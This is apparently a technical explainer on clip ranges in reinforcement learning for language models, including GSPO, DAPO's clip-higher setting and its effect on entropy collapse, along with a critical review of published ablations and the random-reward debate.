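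In this example, a typical token ratio differs from 1 by 0.01, while the sequence ratio differs from 1 by 0.0003. A clip range of 0.2 is 20 times the first difference and more than 600 times the second, so it would practically never clip anything in GSPO, which clips the sequence ratio. A range of 0.0003 to 0.0004 is about as large as the sequence ratio's typical difference from 1, so clipping becomes common. GSPO does clip a far larger share of tokens than GRPO.

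Averaging pulls s strongly toward 1 even when nothing cancels, because many tokens barely move. Suppose that in a response of 1,000 tokens, 990 keep their probability and 10 become 3% more likely. The mean logarithm is 10 × 0.0296 / 1,000, or 0.0003, so s is about 1.0003, even though the whole response has become 1.03¹⁰ = 1.34 times as likely.

The range is less strict than it looks. For a response of 1,000 tokens, bounds of 0.9997 and 1.0004 on s allow the probability of the whole response to fall to 0.74 times its old value or rise to 1.49 times. An upper bound of 1.2 would allow the probability to rise by a factor of 1.2¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 10⁷⁹.

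Zheng, Liu and colleagues divide by the length so that responses of different lengths can share one clip range. The formula above suggests that this only partly works. With σ still at 0.01, the typical movement is 0.001 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.0001 for one of 10,000. The same bounds would then clip short responses often and long ones rarely, unless the policy had shifted most tokens of a long response in the same direction. Their values may therefore not carry over to training on much longer or shorter responses.

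The theoretical argument for GSPO has a gap at the same point. "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" argues that GRPO misuses importance sampling, since a weight based on a single sampled token adds noise without correcting the distribution. But the correction for a whole response would be its full probability ratio, which is 1.34 in the example, whereas GSPO multiplies the advantage by 1.0003. In practice, GSPO weights the tokens of every unclipped response almost as if there were no correction, and uses s mainly to decide which responses to leave out.

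The empirical case is stronger. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and four minibatches per batch, GSPO achieved better training rewards and benchmark results than GRPO with the same compute. It didn't need to replay the old policy's choice of experts, because a change in a few token probabilities hardly affects the average over a response. The comparison covers one model and comes from GSPO's developers, although they say they tuned the GRPO baseline's clip range carefully. It doesn't separate the effect of the narrower range from that of clipping whole responses.

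### Clip ranges in published work

The table lists the range in which each setup leaves the ratio alone.

| Work | Algorithm and task | Ratio | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | PPO, simulated robots | Per action | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Schulman and colleagues | PPO, Atari | Per action | 0.9, rising to 1 | 1.1, falling to 1 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | PPO, simulated robots | Per action | 0.8 | 1.2 |
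| Ouyang and colleagues | PPO, RLHF | Per token | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* | PPO, small language models | Per token | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Zheng, Liu and colleagues, baseline | GRPO, mathematics and code | Per token | 0.8 | 1.27 |
| Zheng, Liu and colleagues, GSPO | GSPO, mathematics and code | Per response | 0.9997 | 1.0004 |

The agreement on 0.2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because so many projects started from the same defaults. The GRPO baseline is more informative because there was a reason to tune it well. It keeps 0.2 for the lower bound but raises the upper one to 0.27, so the probabilities of tokens with positive advantage can rise further before clipping.

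A clip range copied from this table may have a different effect under different training conditions. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.2 with eight steps per batch. In a run with two steps per batch and a low learning rate, that range would rarely clip the ratio, and a search over ε would mostly measure random variation between runs. If such a run becomes unstable, it is better to adjust the learning rate first.

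## Raising the upper bound: the clip-higher setting

Clip-higher sets ε_high above ε_low, which lets the probability of a token with a positive advantage rise further before its gradient becomes zero. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced the setting in *DAPO* (2025), as part of a modified GRPO also called DAPO. They set ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.28, so the clip range runs from 0.8 to 1.28. Compared with a range of 0.8 to 1.2, this directly changes the gradient only for tokens with a positive advantage and a ratio between 1.2 and 1.28, which still contribute to the update under clip-higher.

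### The argument for a higher upper bound

The DAPO team wanted to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to solve competition mathematics. In their first runs with ordinary PPO or GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical, which they attributed to the upper clip.

The argument for raising the upper bound starts from the fact that the bound is multiplicative. It limits the factor by which a token's probability can grow, so a token with a low probability has little room to grow in absolute terms. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the bound at 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the bound would be 1.08, so the upper clip never acts on it because a probability can't exceed 1.

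| Old probability | Probability at a ratio of 1.2 | Probability at a ratio of 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | Out of reach |
| 0.90 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

Suppose a policy nearly always starts a certain kind of algebra problem by expanding the brackets. It can discover that a substitution works better only if it sometimes samples the word that starts the substitution. When that word leads to a correct answer, it gets a positive advantage, but the upper clip limits how fast its probability can grow. The policy's preferred opening faces no such limit if its probability is already high enough. The DAPO paper concludes that the upper clip holds back unlikely "exploration" tokens while the probabilities of likely "exploitation" tokens keep growing, and that this drives the collapse in entropy.

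The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much the clip matters. The range resets every round, so the clip slows a rare token's growth without stopping it. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 and grows by the maximum permitted factor each round passes 0.5 after 22 rounds with a bound of 1.2, and after 16 rounds with a bound of 1.28. In practice, rare tokens grow more slowly under either bound, because the policy has to sample them first. DAPO sampled 16 responses per prompt, so a word with a 1% chance of opening a response has about a 15% chance of opening at least one of the 16.

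The team left ε_low at 0.2 because they expected a larger value to push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and shrink the set of responses the policy can still produce. A token whose probability falls by the full permitted factor in each of ten rounds keeps 11% of its original probability if the lower bound is 0.8, and 4% if the bound is 0.72. This argument covers only rare tokens, and the lower clip's effect on overall entropy is more complicated.

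### What the DAPO experiments measured

Each rollout batch contained 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and training took 16 optimizer steps per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with no KL penalty. By the last step, 15 updates had already changed the policy, so a token's ratio could reach 1.2 if its probability grew by 1.2% per update, and 1.28 if it grew by 1.7%. There were therefore far more chances for the clip to take effect than in the two-step runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, where removing it made little difference.

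The team plotted entropy and accuracy during training with and without clip-higher. Entropy stayed higher with the raised bound, and the policy produced more varied responses. This is good evidence that the upper clip contributes to entropy collapse. It doesn't show that the clip is the only cause, because successful training lowers entropy too.

They also measured the average probability of the tokens that the upper clip cut off, which stayed below 0.2. This fits the argument, but it partly follows from the definition of the ratio, because a token with an old probability above 0.83 can't reach a ratio of 1.2. We also can't tell from the measurement whether those tokens mattered for exploration.

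The team added the techniques one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, to see how each affected accuracy. They tested every version on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, and reported mean@32, the average accuracy over 32 sampled answers per problem.

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
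| + clip-higher | 38 | +2 |
| + a gradual penalty for very long responses | 41 | +3 |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42 | +1 |
| + replacing prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong | 50 | +8 |

Clip-higher adds 2 points, the second-smallest gain in the table. But a cumulative ablation measures each technique only with those above it in the table present and those below it missing, so the same technique might have added more or less in a different position. For example, the technique in the last row helps by ensuring that each prompt in the batch has both correct and incorrect responses. A policy with higher entropy should produce such mixed results more often, so some of the final 8 points may depend on clip-higher. The table can't show whether they do, because it doesn't include a run of the finished recipe without clip-higher.

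The difference is also small for this test. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 2 points correspond to 0.6 of a problem. Averaging over 32 answers reduces the random variation from sampling a trained model's answers, but not the variation between training runs. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would measure that variation.

### Which tokens the upper clip cuts off

If the DAPO argument is right, the upper bound should clip tokens that open new directions in a solution. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found such tokens in *DLER*, where they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, to give shorter answers. Before raising the upper bound, they made word clouds of the tokens it clipped most often. Many were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which mark a change of direction, or "thus" and "also", which continue a line of thought.

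Clipping affected only about 1% of all tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the average probability and entropy of tokens that kept their gradient, tokens cut off by the upper clip, and tokens cut off by the lower clip. Both clipped groups had much lower probabilities than the tokens that kept their gradient. The tokens cut off by the upper clip also came from positions with high entropy, where the policy had several plausible ways to continue.

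The lists of clipped tokens in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) look quite different from the DLER word clouds. Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the DAPO mathematics problems with GRPO, and at step 50 they recorded the 50 tokens that each bound clipped most often. The upper bound was already 1.28. The list for positive advantages includes "Wait", "Next", "Since" and "Instead", but also "the", "in", "to", the digits 1, 4 and 6, a plus sign, and the symbols that open and close a formula. Only about six of the 50 are connecting words like those in the DLER word clouds. The list for negative advantages is similar and includes "However", "Thus" and "Wait" along with commas, digits and articles.

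Qi and colleagues consider most of these tokens important because solutions are made of numbers and mathematical symbols. That is reasonable for a digit in a calculation, but less convincing for "the". A rare digit also isn't exploration in the same sense as a rare "Alternatively", because a wrong digit is a mistake.

The upper bound may explain part of the difference between the two studies. *Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the most frequently clipped tokens at upper bounds of 1.2 and 1.28. At 1.2, clipping mainly affected connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but". At 1.28, clipping was much less frequent and mostly affected common words and punctuation such as "is", "the" and the comma. The DLER word clouds come from before the bound was raised, and the lists from Qi and colleagues from after. The studies also used different models, and a model trained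 to reason at length writes "Wait" and "Hmm" far more often than a base model does.

All of these lists rank tokens by how often they were clipped, which favors common words. Suppose that in a million tokens, "the" appears 40,000 times and is clipped 0.5% of the time, or 200 times, while "Instead" appears 500 times and is clipped 20% of the time, or 100 times. "The" ranks higher, even though any given "Instead" is 40 times as likely to be clipped. A better test of the DAPO argument would report the share of each word's occurrences that were clipped.

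A common word can also be an unlikely choice in its context. If the policy was about to write a formula and sampled "the" instead, the sentence may continue in a new direction, but a ranked list of tokens doesn't show whether this happened. The measurements agree that clipped tokens are usually improbable in context. Qi and colleagues also found this in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where most clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15. At a bound of 1.2, some clipped tokens steer the reasoning, but there is much weaker evidence that unlikely tokens in general drive exploration.

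### Which models benefit

Liu, Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of where clip-higher helps. They used the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, each as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an aligned model, trained further to follow instructions and reason. All runs used PPO's clipped loss without a value model. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and each batch contained eight responses to each of 128 prompts. They tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks.

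Raising the upper bound slowed the fall in entropy for the aligned models and consistently improved their accuracy. For the base models it barely changed entropy, and accuracy sometimes got worse. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that the clip acted on only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens, which means the policy changed very little between updates. They also suggest that base models are less able to find good solutions by exploring.

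The second explanation doesn't fit well with DAPO, which also started from a base model. A difference in how often ratios were clipped seems more likely. The DAPO runs took 16 steps per batch on a much larger model, so more ratios may have reached the bound. If so, the result doesn't show that base models can do without clip-higher. For any model, it is more useful to check how many tokens with positive advantage have ratios above 1.2.

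It is less clear why accuracy got worse for the base models. If the clip rarely acted, the drop could be variation between runs. But even a small share of tokens can matter. Qi and colleagues trained a model without a clip and traced its collapse to harmful updates that never exceeded about 0.5% of the total, although those updates were on tokens with negative advantage.

The gains for the aligned models also need some caution. In the baseline runs of Liu, Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised these models' accuracy by only about 2%, so the differences between clip settings fall within a small improvement. The shaded bands around their curves show how much a smoothed curve fluctuates over time, not the range across repeated runs.

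*DLER* provides a cleaner test of the effect on entropy. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B twice with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response, once with the ordinary upper bound and once with a higher one. With the higher bound, entropy dropped at first and then rose again. Their full recipe recovered the accuracy the model had lost from shortening its answers, but that recipe also included dynamic sampling (the last technique in the DAPO table), so the higher bound may not be the only cause of the recovery.

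### Evidence from PPO with a value model

These experiments all used GRPO or a similar method without a value model. With PPO, tokens in the same response can have advantages of opposite signs, so the upper clip affects a different set of tokens and the results might not apply to PPO.

The best evidence that they do comes from *VAPO* (2025), another ByteDance project. VAPO is PPO with a value model and several changes for long reasoning, including clip-higher. Qwen2.5-32B scored 60 on AIME 2024 when trained with VAPO, compared with 50 for DAPO and 5 for ordinary PPO. *VAPO* gives the same reasons as *DAPO* for raising ε_high and keeping ε_low small.

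They then removed one technique at a time from the finished recipe. Without clip-higher, the score fell from 60 to 46. Three runs of the full method scored between 60 and 61, so the 14-point drop is far larger than the variation between them. Runs without clip-higher might vary more, since a run whose entropy collapses can fail early or late.

The 2 points in the DAPO table are the gain from adding clip-higher to an unfinished recipe, and the 14 points here are the loss from removing it from a complete one, so neither is a general estimate of how much clip-higher helps. Other parts of VAPO may also have made the raised bound more useful. For example, VAPO adds a loss that trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, which tends to narrow the policy's distribution, and clip-higher may offset that narrowing.

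ByteDance used the same clip range in *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a version of PPO that starts updating the policy before long responses are finished. With ε_low at 0.2 and ε_high at 0.28, Qwen2.5-32B scored 62 on AIME 2024, and training took up to 60% less time. The paper compares whole algorithms, so this result shows that clip-higher can be part of a strong PPO recipe, but not how much it contributed. DAPO and VAPO also came from ByteDance and used the same base model and test. Removing clip-higher from PPO on another model, in an independent experiment, would be more informative than a fourth result from this setup.

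### When clip-higher is not enough

The book *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) documents training runs on a small number of GPUs and describes a case in which clip-higher only delayed the collapse. One series of runs trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns.

The first version had no entropy control, and entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The next two added an entropy bonus. With the larger bonus, entropy exploded and the model produced incoherent text, and the smaller bonus didn't keep entropy stable either. The fourth version used clip-higher alone. Entropy fell more slowly and the run looked healthy for a while, but it eventually collapsed as well.

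According to Verma, clip-higher removes an obstacle to increasing the probability of rare tokens but leaves in place the pressure that lowers entropy, since training keeps reinforcing whatever already succeeds. Verma also warns that if a test run ends before entropy collapses, clip-higher can appear to have prevented the collapse when it only delayed it.

The fifth version kept the upper bound at 1.28 and added Clip-Cov, which selects some of the tokens whose probability and advantage are both far above average and removes their gradient. Updates on such tokens further raise probabilities that are already high. In this run, Clip-Cov removed the gradient for 0.02% of tokens, and entropy then fell from 0.73 to 0.64 without collapsing.

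This doesn't prove that Clip-Cov made the difference, because the fifth version also used a new reward that gave credit for good search behavior only when the answer was correct. The accuracy results are even less reliable. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but on only about 36 questions, so the standard error is about 8 points. When Verma tested the fifth version on 500 questions, it scored 44.0%. The series is useful as a report of what can happen to entropy in a search agent, but it provides little evidence about which setting gives the best agent.

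Qi and colleagues had the opposite problem of excessively high entropy in five larger experiments that used GRPO with bounds of 0.8 and 1.27 as a baseline. Four of the experiments used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and one used an 8-billion-parameter model. One of the baseline runs collapsed. Their own method, which limits a measure of divergence between the policies instead of the ratio, was more stable and scored higher.

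They were testing a rival to clip-higher, and their setup may have made ratio clipping look worse. They computed the ratio with probabilities recorded by the generation software, which differ from those the training software computes. This mismatch distorts the ratios of rare tokens most, so the clip may have removed some of those tokens from the update for reasons unrelated to learning. Still, a bound close to the usual 1.28 left entropy too high in these runs, while clip-higher didn't stop entropy from collapsing in Verma's, so there is no reason to expect one fixed value to suit every run.

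### How far to raise the bound

The value of 0.28 comes from DAPO, and many later projects copied it. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested several values of ε_high between 0.20 and 0.32 on the two aligned Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model improved steadily as the bound rose and did best at 0.32, the highest value tested. The 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28 and showed no steady trend. Liu, Liu and colleagues call the pattern in the smaller model an apparent "scaling law", which is a strong term for a trend over such a narrow range. Two models are also too few to show that smaller models need a higher bound. An ε_high of 0.28 is a sensible starting value, but the best value for a given model may be higher.

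*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proposes ADAPO, a method that adjusts ε_high during training and keeps ε_low at 0.2. ε_high starts at 0.28. When the policy's entropy is below its initial level, ADAPO multiplies ε_high by 1.05, up to a maximum of 0.32. When entropy is above that level, ADAPO multiplies ε_high by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.2. From its starting value, ε_high reaches the maximum after three consecutive increases or the minimum after seven consecutive decreases.

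ADAPO could in principle respond to both of the failures above, because *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the bound move in either direction. However, its range is narrow. If clip-higher at 0.28 only delays a collapse, raising it to 0.32 may only delay the collapse a little longer.

Lowering the upper bound may also help at times, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and a high upper bound lets training reinforce that reasoning faster. Liu, Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false problems from their training data because a model can get them right by luck. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) lowers the upper bound when there is less reason to trust the correct answers in a batch. It keeps the lower bound fixed, on the grounds that wrong answers are still a clear signal.

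*UP* (2026) removes the upper limit for correct responses and keeps DAPO's limits for incorrect ones. It argues that correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so finding one is of little use if the clip discards its gradient. This follows DAPO's reasoning to its conclusion, but it also removes the protection against reinforcing responses that were correct by luck.

Qi and colleagues tested a limited form of this idea on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They removed the upper bound only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and compared the result with ordinary clip-higher at 0.28. Entropy stayed high, but the model didn't learn significantly faster. Training became both faster and stable only when they also removed the lower bound for those tokens.

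## Why the upper and lower clips push entropy in opposite directions

Clip-higher weakens only the upper clip, but the lower clip also affects entropy. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derived mathematically that the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it, and they tested this with GRPO. ("Clip-high" in their title means the upper clip, not clip-higher.) If they are right, lowering ε_low should also keep entropy up, because it makes the lower clip act sooner.

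### A three-token example with random rewards

The effect is easiest to see when the rewards contain no information. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each response earns a reward. Each token is then equally likely to have a positive or a negative advantage, and without clipping the upward and downward updates cancel on average.

Clipping upsets the balance between updates that raise a token's probability and updates that lower it. When the token's ratio is above the upper bound, the clip removes only the updates that would raise its probability, so the probability tends to fall. When the ratio is below the lower bound, the clip removes only the updates that would lower the probability, so it tends to rise.

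Suppose the old policy gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" and "Melbourne" 0.05 each. After a few steps on random rewards, "Sydney" has risen to 0.07 and "Melbourne" has fallen to 0.03. With ε = 0.2 on both sides, "Sydney" is above the clipping range and "Melbourne" is below it. Each advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Token | Current probability | Ratio | Average update after clipping | Effect on entropy |
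|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.07 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.080 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.047 |

"Sydney" and "Melbourne" are both unlikely tokens, so lowering the probability of "Sydney" makes the policy more certain, and raising the probability of "Melbourne" makes it less certain. The last column lists the effects per unit of step size, calculated with the formula below. They add up to −0.033, so entropy falls even though the rewards don't favor any token.

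The upper clip has the larger effect here because the formula weights each token by its current probability. Both tokens started at 0.05, but the one above the range has gained probability and the one below it has lost some. This may partly explain why the upper clip also has the larger effect in the experiments.

### How the entropy change splits into three terms

Park and colleagues start from the gradient of the clipped objective with respect to a token's ratio. This gradient equals A, the unclipped gradient, plus a correction that cancels A when the clip takes effect. The change in entropy after one step therefore splits into an unclipped term and one correction for each clip.

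They derive the split for the ordinary policy gradient and for the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy's distribution changes instead of how much its weights change. The natural version multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor that depends on its gradient, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Write u for a token's surprisal, −log π(token), which is high for unlikely tokens. Entropy H is the average surprisal. For a small step size η, the entropy in a given context changes by about

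η·d·( E[A·(u − H)] + p·E[max(−A, 0)·(u − H) | below] − q·E[max(A, 0)·(u − H) | above] )

The averages E are over tokens drawn from the current policy. "Below" means the token's ratio is under 1 − ε_low, which happens with probability p, and "above" means it is over 1 + ε_high, which happens with probability q. The factor d is how often the old policy reaches this context.

The unclipped term is negative when likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages. With random rewards it is zero, because the advantage is independent of the token. If the tokens a clip affects are more surprising than average, the lower-clip term raises entropy and the upper-clip term lowers it.

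In the example, H is 0.386 and the surprisal of "Sydney" is 2.659, so the upper-clip term is −0.07 × 0.5 × (2.659 − 0.386), or −0.080. An exact step with η·d = 0.1 changes the three probabilities to 0.9017, 0.0667 and 0.0316. This lowers entropy from 0.386 to 0.383, close to what the formula predicts.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the direction of a token's update with the direction that raises entropy. Raising the probability of a likely token or lowering that of an unlikely one usually reduces entropy, and the opposite updates usually increase it. In the paper's training runs, entropy fell steadily when the probabilities of unlikely tokens could drop further before the lower clip took effect. This supports the less familiar half of the claim by Park and colleagues, which implies that weakening the lower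 clip should reduce entropy.

### Why the direction depends on the model

The clips would have the opposite effects on entropy if they mainly affected likely tokens. If a policy has only two tokens and the probability of one rises from 0.50 to 0.62, that token's ratio is 1.24, so the upper clip removes its upward updates. The token is now the more likely one, so limiting its rise keeps the distribution more even, which raises entropy.

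Park and colleagues rule out such cases with their heavy-head assumption, which requires that in every context the policy visits, one "head" token has a probability of at least 1 − δ₀, for some small δ₀. A head token with probability 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, and for small enough steps its ratio can't fall below 0.8 either. Any token whose ratio is outside the range must then be one of the other, unlikely tokens, and its surprisal exceeds the entropy.

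They measured how often this holds while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the share of positions at which the most likely token reached each probability.

| Training step | At least 0.70 | At least 0.90 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 240 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

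Larger models show a similar pattern even before RLVR. Across five benchmarks, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 76% to 86% of positions for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and at 50% to 70% for Llama3-70B-Instruct.

The theorem's condition on δ₀ gets stricter as the vocabulary grows. For 150,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen2.5's vocabulary, the head token needs a probability of roughly 98.7%. The right-hand column is therefore the relevant one, and at the start of training more than a third of positions fall outside the theorem. Those are the uncertain positions, where most of the entropy is and where *DLER* found that the upper clip tends to act. The clips may well have the same effect there, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but only experiments can show whether they do.

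A policy that gives every token nearly the same probability should show no bias, because each token's surprisal is then close to the entropy and u − H is close to zero. Park and colleagues tested this on a randomly initialized Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on random rewards for 30 epochs and narrowed the clip range to ±0.02, because the clip almost never took effect at ±0.2. Entropy varied by only about 0.00004 during training, and removing either clip made little difference. The bias in language models therefore comes from both the clip and the shape of the pretrained distribution.

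### Testing each clip separately

With coin-flip rewards and ε = 0.2 on both sides, the entropy of a pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell during training. Widening the upper range or narrowing the lower range raised entropy, and the opposite changes reduced it, as the theory predicts. Entropy also fell in 1-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models, although the OLMo run used ε = 0.1 because it converged slowly. The pattern held with a small KL penalty and with several other kinds of random reward, including draws from a normal distribution.

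The theory assumes each context has its own parameters, whereas a language model shares its weights across contexts. Language-model training also normally uses AdamW, an optimizer whose steps depend on earlier gradients. To test whether the result holds despite these differences, Park and colleagues compared four versions of the same update on Qwen2.5-3B, with real rewards.

They first took one step in which every ratio was 1, so neither clip had any effect. They then copied the model, optimizer state, training data and random-number state, and took the second step four times from that same state, with neither clip, only the lower clip, only the upper clip, or both. Any difference in entropy between these runs must come from the clips. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and data, using about 397,000 response tokens in total.

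| Clip added | Change in entropy without the other clip | Change in entropy with the other clip |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

This test is the strongest evidence for the theory, because nothing else varied. The upper clip's effect was more than twice as large as the lower clip's, and together they reduced entropy by about 0.0009 in a single step. The test doesn't show how such differences accumulate over hundreds of steps, because the policy and the set of clipped tokens keep changing.

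Park and colleagues found the same ordering in full training runs with real rewards. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, entropy ended higher without the upper clip and lower without the lower clip. However, removing the upper clip had made entropy rise with random rewards, while with real rewards entropy still fell during training.

Suppose "Canberra" has an advantage of +1 in the example and the two wrong cities have −1. The unclipped term is then −0.51. The upper clip has no effect because "Sydney" now has a negative advantage, and the lower clip contributes only +0.09. Entropy falls mainly because training reinforces an answer that was already likely. Clipping also contributes to entropy collapse, but no setting of the two bounds removes the effect of this reinforcement.

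### What removing a clip does to accuracy

Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the DAPO mathematics problems with each clip removed in turn. They removed the upper clip by setting ε_high to infinity, and the lower clip by setting ε_low to 1, since the ratio can't fall below zero. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

| Setting | Average pass@32 | Average mean@32 | AIME 2024 pass@32 | MATH-500 pass@32 |
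|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clips at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 26.3 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| No lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 24.9 ± 7.0 | 80.0 ± 14.4 |
| No upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 38.2 ± 2.5 | 85.7 ± 11.3 |

Removing the upper clip raised average pass@32 by 5 points and left mean@32 almost unchanged. A single attempt was about as likely to be correct as before, but a set of 32 attempts was more likely to include a correct answer. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose by 12 points, or three to four more problems out of 30.

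The 5-point gain is a little over two standard errors with three runs per setting, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The gain on AIME 2024 is clearer. The large spread on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, suggests that at least one run without the upper clip did much worse than the others, so removing the clip may have made training less reliable. The scores come from around step 200, and a longer run could still become unstable.

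The losses from removing the lower clip are less certain. Average pass@32 fell by 3.3 points, about one standard error, and average mean@32 fell by 2.4 points, about two standard errors. The direction of these drops still fits the theory and supports the decision in *DAPO* to leave ε_low unchanged while raising ε_high.

In a smaller experiment, Park and colleagues varied both bounds at once, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with 15 combinations of ε_high (0.2, 0.25 and 0.3) and ε_low (from 0.1 to 0.3). Settings with higher entropy had consistently higher pass@32, while mean@32 showed no clear trend. Entropy exploded at every ε_high when ε_low was 0.1, but not when it was 0.15. A narrower lower range can therefore preserve entropy, but narrowing it slightly too far may make training unstable. The threshold of 0.1 comes from one small model on easy problems and may differ for other models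 or problems.

### The dispute over random rewards

Training with random rewards can improve a model's test scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from random rewards.

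Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clip, because random advantages average to zero and so the unclipped gradient should not favor any behavior. Both *DAPO* and a slide presentation of *Spurious Rewards* rely on the same asymmetry, that the upper clip can stop updates from raising the probability of unlikely tokens but never of very likely ones. Training therefore amplifies whatever the model already tends to write.

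In Qwen2.5-Math, one such tendency is to reason in Python-like code without running it. During training on spurious rewards, the share of such responses rose from 65% to more than 90%. Qwen2.5-Math is more accurate when it reasons this way, so its scores rose too. Other models have different habits, which would explain why they gained little. When Shao and colleagues removed the clip or avoided it in several ways, performance became more erratic and improved little or not at all on average.

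In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and disagreed. Their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without the clip and sometimes got worse with it. The clip affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the upper clip's correction, and concluded that the correction is too small to provide a useful learning signal.

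That calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part is mostly noise that cancels over many updates, while the clip's correction keeps favoring the same kinds of tokens. If every update combined random noise of size 17 with a steady drift of size 1, the accumulated drift would match the typical accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, updates, so even a small bias can matter. The runs that improved without any clip are harder to reconcile with the account in *Spurious Rewards*.

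The two teams agree more closely on entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues found that entropy fell with the clip and rose without it, in line with the results of Park and colleagues. They also explain the rise. When a policy chooses between two options and gives one a probability above about 0.82, random updates without a clip raise entropy on average. The first-order formula leaves out this effect because it is proportional to the square of the step size. The same effect lowers entropy when the two probabilities are closer together.

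To explain the gains in accuracy, Chen, Li and colleagues propose that stronger models suffer less from wrong rewards. For a group of G responses of which n are correct, they calculate how much of the advantage that correct responses should have received is lost when the rewards are random. The expected loss is

n·(G − n) / G

For 16 responses, this is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. A strong model therefore has less to lose, and its accuracy should fluctuate less during training, which matches their curves.

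But this doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. The expected loss equals the total advantage that the correct responses would have received under accurate rewards, so random rewards give correct responses no net advantage on average, whatever the model's strength. The formula is also symmetric, so the expected loss is as small for a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 as for one with 14.

Benchmark contamination is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RLVR with unreliable rewards, cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%, which suggests the Qwen model had seen many of them in training. Gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer benchmark.

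Chen, Li and colleagues reply that some other models improve too. Without the clip, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. The gain makes contamination of Qwen2.5-Math an incomplete explanation, and the collapse illustrates the clip's stabilizing role. On harder AIME problems, the same team found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress with random rewards.

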